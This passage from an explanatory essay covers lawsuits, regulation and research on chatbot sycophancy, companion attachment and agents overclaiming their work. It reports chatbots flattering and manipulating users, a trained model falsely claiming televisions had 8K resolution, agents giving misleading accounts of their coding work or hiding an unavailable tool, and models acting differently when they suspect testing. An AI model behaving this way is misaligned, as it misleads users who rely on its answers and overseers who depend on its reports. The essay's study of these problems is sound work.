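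The ban also left the characters much the same for adults. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* quotes Meetali Jain, a lawyer who represented Garcia, as saying that the ban "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently". She added that adults can be susceptible to manipulation too.

### The states and the bankruptcy

The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character.AI in January, the day after news of the settlements, alleging that the product encourages suicide, self-injury, isolation and psychological manipulation. In May, Pennsylvania took legal action over a character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake license number, as CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports.

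Other states had been investigating since Garcia's lawsuit. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, 40 attorneys general told the court what they would want from a buyer. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarizes their filing, which lists "possible violations" such as inadequate age checks, minors' exposure to sexual and violent content, and misleading claims about safety. The states had tried to negotiate terms with the company before the bankruptcy but reached no agreement.

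Their conditions include better age checks, limits on open-ended chat for minors, crisis safeguards and the removal of characters that pose as therapists or doctors. They also want to bar the owner from training models on users' chats except as users have validly agreed. That could affect adults too, since a company can learn from chat logs what keeps people talking. But none of the conditions in the summary would stop a character from pleading with an adult who tries to say goodbye.

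The states have reason to want binding terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company restricted minors' access voluntarily and that a new owner could reverse the change.

It is hard to tell how much the legal trouble contributed to the bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems.

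On December 2, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by a venture fund, to buy its app and business. Smirks and Pangs offered $24.7 million in cash, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. That is about $2 for each of Character.AI's 12 million users. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the whole bid at more than $32 million, including other consideration, and confirms that Disney won its bid for a technology license. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. A judge still had to approve both sales, with a hearing set for December 7.

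Bankruptcy could leave claims for past harm partly unpaid. Character.AI estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, and it hopes to resolve all the legal claims through the bankruptcy case. A buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the business free of most earlier claims. The new owner may therefore pay nothing for harm that earlier versions of the characters allegedly caused, though it can still be sued over any new harm.

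Former insiders may still face liability. Realtid's Swedish article *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that the judge let the sale process continue over the states' objections but did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and former employees had negotiated. The court may consider the releases later.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the claims about adults

The lawsuits against OpenAI deal more directly with flattery. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025. Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. They also blamed GPT-4o's design, arguing that its memory, humanlike empathy and constant validation made him dependent on it. OpenAI has denied responsibility in court and has introduced parental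 controls.

Later cases involve adults. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes seven lawsuits from November 2025 that accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o without adequate safeguards. In another lawsuit, the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman alleges that ChatGPT contributed to her son's delusions before he killed her and himself. The alleged harm extended to someone who was not part of the conversation, and no dissatisfied user's cancellation could have reflected it.

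In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Character.AI, Replika and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They asked for safeguards and testing, but the letter was not legally binding.

On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI separately, in the strongest attempt to apply consumer-protection law to flattery. Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of deceiving adults as well as hurting children. Arizona's attorney general alleged that ChatGPT has "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails", according to RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). If a court accepts that theory, training that rewards agreement could itself become a legal risk.

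The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo.tv, 2026) reports that they also want OpenAI to give up profits it made from young users who were harmed. This remedy would take away the gain from the behavior instead of just adding a cost to it. The size of the gain would be hard to prove, since outsiders have never been able to separate the revenue due to flattery from the rest of ChatGPT's revenue.

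An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. The states' allegations have not been proven in court, nor have the similar ones Florida made in June. OpenAI also faces dozens of lawsuits from private plaintiffs.

A trial could reveal information that the market has not. In Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), four former government technologists ask what OpenAI knew about sycophancy before the April 2025 update, who approved the release, and how the company informed users afterward. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents on these questions, possibly including the tests that measured how often people returned. But OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT by the time the eight states sued, so an order to change the product would apply to a different model.

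### What the companion rules require

Legislators and regulators have also written rules for companion chatbots, mostly about disclosure, crises and children.

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must protect those users from sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

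An early version of the bill would also have required reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use it more. Legislators removed that provision, which was the part aimed most directly at engagement.

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to remind users of every age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day for violations.

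These duties cost companies little and leave the commercial incentive mostly intact. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never reach the three-hour reminder. Neither law specifically forbids a chatbot from hinting at "one more thing" when the user says goodbye. The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI described above rest on older law, such as product liability and consumer protection, so they do not test whether the companion laws work.

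In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protect minors, as MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* reports. The other companies were Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency also asked how the companies make money from engagement. Such orders only collect information. They do not accuse a company of breaking the law or require it to change a product.

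In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority announced a €5 million fine against Replika's developer, more than two years after its original order against the app. Unlike the American lawsuits, this case ended in findings that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had not adequately explained that use, and had failed to check users' ages. The authority made no finding that emotional attachment to a companion was harmful. Replika could comply by fixing its privacy notices and age checks while leaving adults' companions as affectionate as before.

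China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on July 15, 2026. Regulators' December 2025 draft dealt with design much more directly than the American laws do. It would have forbidden providers to make emotional dependence or the replacement of human relationships a design goal. It would also have required apps to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, make leaving easy, and stop the conversation when the user asked. The exit requirements would have ruled out the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas found. Companies must now follow the final wording rather than the draft. A ban on a design goal may be hard to enforce if a model learns clingy behavior that no one intended.

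### Which behaviors the law reaches

Minors' attachment to companions draws the most legal attention. The American companion laws hardly touch the other behaviors.

| Behavior | American companion laws | Legal cases | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors' attachment to companions | Break reminders and limits on sexual material | Garcia, four similar cases and Kentucky | Settlements on undisclosed terms, no finding of a defect |
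| Adults' attachment | Disclosure and crisis procedures | Part of the eight states' claims against OpenAI | No finding |
| Flattery of adults | No specific limit | Family lawsuits and the eight states' claims | No finding |
| Overclaiming by agents | Work tools are largely exempt | Only related cases about other false claims | Small payments |

Flattery of adults is hard to sue over because most of it causes no measurable injury. If a chatbot tells a woman she was right to skip her sister's wedding, she may lose the relationship, but she would struggle to prove that a different answer would have saved it. Plaintiffs therefore sue over suicides, killings and severe delusions. A developer can reduce the risk of such lawsuits by detecting users in crisis and treating them differently, without making its chatbot less flattering to everyone else.

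Ordinary law seems to fit overclaiming better, because the agent makes a false statement about a service that someone bought. The closest decisions involve other kinds of false statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its website chatbot misinformed him about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer, even though the correct policy appeared elsewhere on the site. But it was the business using the chatbot that paid, and the passenger could prove the error by comparing the answer with the policy.

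The FTC also took action in 2024 against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The complaint was about the company's advertising, not an agent's account of its own work. But regulators could take a similar approach if a company advertises that its agent reads every file, because they can test that claim.

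Contract law often offers customers little help. Developers commonly limit their liability in their terms and tell users to check the output themselves. The manager who loses $6,000 a year to false reports on $20 jobs would have to discover which reports were false, prove the losses and pay a lawyer more than she could recover. A large company with a negotiated contract could do better, particularly if the contract required complete logs of the agent's work.

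## Ways to make these behaviors unprofitable

Lawsuits and fines usually come after a company has made money from a behavior. Other remedies could work sooner by changing what a chatbot learns from, what its users see, what its developer aims for, or what its buyers can do.

Many of these remedies are weak alone. The hypothetical companion app in the profit formula gains $3.30 per user from its behavior. A warning that raised the share of users who notice the behavior from 20% to 60% would reduce the gain only to $1.90, because most users who noticed would stay anyway. Making it easier to leave, so that 30% of users who blame the app quit instead of 10%, would also reduce the gain to $1.90, because few users would have noticed the behavior. With both changes, the app would lose $2.30 per user.

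### Ratings that wait for the outcome

A man who asks a chatbot about his plan to open a bakery rates the answer before he knows whether the plan will work, so training on his rating rewards the chatbot for raising his hopes.

When OpenAI withdrew an update that made its model flatter users in April 2025, it said it was changing how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Long-term measures can mislead too, since a survey sent six months later mostly reaches people who still use the product.

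Another approach is to show people the consequences of an answer before they rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated consequences, since waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful. In its main example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications of three televisions, but the customer can't. She asks questions and decides what to buy, and another AI model then works out whether the purchase meets her needs. An evaluator, also played by an AI model, rates the chatbot only after that.

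The two kinds of rating measure different things:

immediate rating ≈ average of U, given what the user now believes

hindsight rating ≈ average of U, given what the simulation predicts will happen

U is how well the user's decision turns out. A chatbot can raise the immediate rating just by making the user more hopeful, but it can raise the hindsight rating only by leading her to a better decision. In the experiments, U was 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if she bought a television without the feature she needed. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of a suitable television divided by the price she paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 scored 0.8.

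As the researchers trained a model on immediate ratings, simulated users' satisfaction rose while their actual utility fell. In one example about televisions, the model falsely claimed that two of them had 8K resolution. A model trained on hindsight ratings, given after users had seen the outcome, said that none did.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one model or the other.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
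|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average U | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

The honest model scored almost as well at the time and more than a point higher afterward. A real shop would have its own reason to prefer the honest model, because returns cost it money. But the participants weren't spending their own money on televisions, and they read answers that the models had written in advance.

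The method suits questions with a checkable outcome, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, which a specification sheet can settle. There is no comparable way to settle whether a woman should have skipped her sister's wedding. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation don't give the chatbot an incentive to deceive, because its answers can't influence the simulated facts. That seems right, but a simulation that is too optimistic about bakeries would still train the chatbot to be too optimistic about them.

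Training on hindsight ratings also reduced general flattery only slightly. On one standard test, the sycophancy score was 68.5% before training, 70% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings.

### Tests that can block a release

HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, reached the public because managers trusted its A/B test results over staff who thought it felt wrong. OpenAI later promised to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests looked good. The promise matters most when a model with behavior problems tests well, and keeping it then means giving up a measured gain in return visits.

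Developers now publish some relevant results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers user well-being, and *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's sycophancy scores for that model and its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers false reports and emotional reliance.

| Model | What the developer tested | Result |
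|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sycophancy, from 1 to 10 (lower is better) | 1.60, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | User well-being | Broadly comparable to Opus 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Misleading statements about its own coding work | About a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate |
| GPT-6 Astra | Failing to admit that its search tool was unavailable | About a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate |
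| GPT-6 Astra | Handling emotional reliance in long simulated conversations | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol |

These results suggest that developers can greatly reduce false reports from one model to the next. They don't show how often customers would see false reports, because OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to produce dishonesty and left out the standard instructions it uses in its products to discourage it.

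A buyer can't use the table to decide whether Claude or GPT is more honest, because each company ran its own tests. Independent results aren't enough to decide either, because Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models. They also describe two tests of how well models resist a user's objections, which produced different rankings.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that two Claude models released in November 2026 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

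Reducing flattery too far also causes problems. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but noted that it could dampen users' enthusiasm. A release test that only penalizes agreement would favor a chatbot that objects to everything, so the test also needs cases in which the user is right.

### Putting the record next to the report

Software could use the log to add a line such as "Opened 60 of 100 files" to an agent's report. The agent wouldn't write this line, so it couldn't exaggerate it. This should also take little computing power, since it requires no AI judgment.

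The bigger obstacle is commercial, because an agent that truthfully reports opening 60 of 100 files looks worse than a rival that gives no figure. This could change if buyers came to expect the figure. A developer whose agents open every file would gain by disclosing it, and buyers would start to wonder about the developers that didn't. The next most thorough developer would then do better to disclose its figure too, and so on down to the least thorough. This process, which economists call unraveling, depends on buyers treating a missing figure as a bad sign, which most don't yet do with agents.

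Developers could also game the count of files opened. Training an agent to score well on it might teach the agent to open every contract but read only one line of each. Automatic checks such as FaithDetector go further by comparing each claim with the log, but they require another AI model to read everything.

OpenAI's system card for Astra says that the company already monitors the model for misaligned behavior whenever customers have it use tools, at "significant compute cost". If OpenAI gave customers a summary of what this monitoring found in their own jobs, more of them would notice false reports.

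### Labels and a choice of styles

Cheng and colleagues found that labels and a more neutral tone do little against flattery. "So it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions," said Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, in ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

Style settings also have this problem. OpenAI responded to its flattering update partly by promising a choice of default personalities, since one default can't suit 500 million people. But a user who picks a drier personality may get fewer compliments and just as much agreement. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction for researchers, who can count stock phrases of praise but must check separately whether the model endorsed something it shouldn't have.

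A setting that did reduce agreement would help people who want to hear objections. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three unlabeled versions, more than half picked the sycophantic one. People who most need an objection may be the least likely to ask for it. A company that offers the setting can then keep any revenue from flattery while saying that its users chose to be flattered.

It might matter when users choose how critical an AI should be. Someone who asks for a tough critic while calm may be glad of it later, during a quarrel. But if he can switch it off with one tap then, he probably will.

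### Promises about engagement

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that "less time in the product" is often a sign that ChatGPT worked, and that the company's goal is not to hold people's attention. Such a promise is easy to publish, but it could still matter because employees and journalists can quote it when the company seems to break it.

Outsiders can check whether a company keeps a promise only where it affects something visible. They can see whether ChatGPT ends its answers with teasers or suggests a break, but not which measures managers used to approve a new version, how heavily training weighted users' ratings, or whether anyone's bonus depended on usage. Two months after OpenAI's statement, an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users, which the public learned about from the New York Times. OpenAI could say that the goal was consistent with its promise, since people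 can use ChatGPT every day without spending much time on it.

A company's promise would be more useful if it named the measures the company uses to approve releases. *Position* recommends that developers state whether each mode of a chatbot aims at engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. It also recommends that they rerun the same tests after every major update and publish any change. Anthropic's sycophancy scores for successive models are a partial example, though Anthropic runs the test itself.

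### A chatbot trained for well-being

*Position* argues that developers should offer at least one widely available mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in and choose the chatbot's role: a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks the problem through with them, or a "coach" that challenges them when it matters. The chatbot would briefly explain its objections, and users could overrule it.

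This needs different training because rating answers one at a time doesn't reveal harm that builds up over many answers. For example, a woman might keep asking an AI whether a man who rarely replies to her is interested. "He's probably just busy" is a fair answer the first time, but after a month of such answers, she has put off facing the truth.

The paper describes three kinds of training signal that could help, each requiring more resources than the one before. The first scores each answer for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The second uses a model trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by their results, for example by asking people weeks later whether they regret what they did.

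*Position* answers the objection that a company shouldn't decide what is good for its users. It says users would opt in and could always overrule the chatbot, though it concedes that defaults and labels can still steer people. That meets most of the objection for adults, but it leaves awkward cases, such as the man who chose the coach and now writes, "Just tell me the bakery is a good idea." The chatbot would answer him differently depending on whether it respected this request or his earlier one.

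Measurement is the harder problem. Follow-up surveys get few replies, people's lives change for reasons unrelated to a chatbot, and the company would have to ask users about their marriages and moods. *Position* replies that developers already train on engagement and satisfaction, and that this affects people's lives without anyone auditing the results. This shows current measures are poor, but a new one could also be too poor to train on. The paper suggests using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once they prove valid, which seems sensible.

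A company could do a good deal to reduce these behaviors without retraining its model, since the accuracy instruction that Naveed and Fain tested helped a model resist pressure. Some people think adding roles and instructions to an existing model makes new training unnecessary, but *Position* argues that a model trained for approval will keep working against such instructions.

An opt-in mode without flattery costs a company less than changing the default, because users who enjoy flattery can keep it. But it wouldn't make flattery unprofitable among users who never turn it on.

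### Buyers who can check, penalize and leave

A business can test an agent before buying it. It could give several agents the same 100 contracts, three of them unsigned, and compare each agent's report with its log. It could also argue with a chatbot to see whether the chatbot gives in. A day of staff time is easier to justify when buying 200 subscriptions than when buying one, so small buyers would benefit from published results.

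A test result can go out of date without the buyer noticing. According to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model on September 22, 2026, and three days later replaced it with a version that repeated itself less, under the same API name. That change was presumably an improvement, but a developer could make an agent less thorough in the same way. Buyers can ask for a version that won't change, or repeat the test after each update.

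After the purchase, customers can catch false claims by checking a few reports at random. Suppose a manager receives 100 reports, 30 of which contain a false claim, and runs a detector on five chosen at random. If the detector catches 87% of reports with false claims, she has about a 78% chance of catching at least one. In the coding-tool example, even a few customers like her would make overclaiming unprofitable. But she also needs a better agent to switch to, and Smyth and colleagues found none that was reliably honest about incomplete reviews.

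Customers who pay per result can audit the results. In the invented example of the shop that uses Fin, 400 people left without asking for more help, and the shop paid $99 for the 100 who had given up. The shop could phone 100 of the 400 and ask whether their problem was solved. About 25 would say no, so the shop would estimate that it had wasted roughly $65 to $135. At $2 a call, the audit would cost $200, more than the shop could recover. A shop with 100 times as many customers could make the same number of calls and find about $9,900 in wasted spending.

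A refund alone wouldn't deter overbilling, since the developer would only give back what it should never have charged. If the shop audits one month in ten, the penalty has to be at least ten times the $99 overcharge, or $990, to cancel the expected gain. The contract also has to define a result more strictly than Intercom does, for example by requiring that the customer doesn't return with the same problem through any channel for two weeks.

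Finally, customers could take their history with them when they switch services. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years may stay because it remembers her projects. If a rival could import those memories, she would have less to lose by leaving. European law already gives people the right to a copy of the data they have given a service, but a file of old messages helps only if the rival can use it.

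Portability would probably help less with companion apps. If the man moved his chat history to a rival app, the rival would have the details about his daughter and his bad knee but might still not sound like Mia, his current companion. The history would also show the rival what kind of flattery he likes.

### Has reducing these behaviors ever paid?

No developer has published a case in which it reduced flattery, attachment or overclaiming, changed nothing else, and maintained its retention or revenue. Such a case would show that a company can treat users better without losing money, at least in that product.

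In a shopping study by Liang and colleagues, people were about as satisfied with the honest chatbot as with the comparison chatbot before they learned the outcome, and much more satisfied with the honest one afterward. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked a chatbot slightly more when it was less sycophantic, but neither study followed paying customers.

OpenAI probably has better evidence. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on a site that collects AI test results, lists preliminary figures from early A/B tests of GPT-5. Sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. A company that runs an A/B test on live users can normally see how many in each group come back, but OpenAI hasn't published those numbers. They wouldn't isolate the effect of flattery, because GPT-5 differed from the older model in many other ways, but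 they would show whether people returned to a much less flattering ChatGPT.

Honesty is easier to sell in an agent than in a companion. OpenAI advertises Astra as its most aligned model and tells customers they can "delegate tasks with greater confidence". This is marketing, but it suggests that OpenAI expects trustworthiness to attract business. When fees are based on usage, a manager who trusts an agent with 1,000 contracts instead of 100 pays about ten times as much. A developer that can prove its agent's reports are true may therefore earn more than one that hides gaps in the agent's work.
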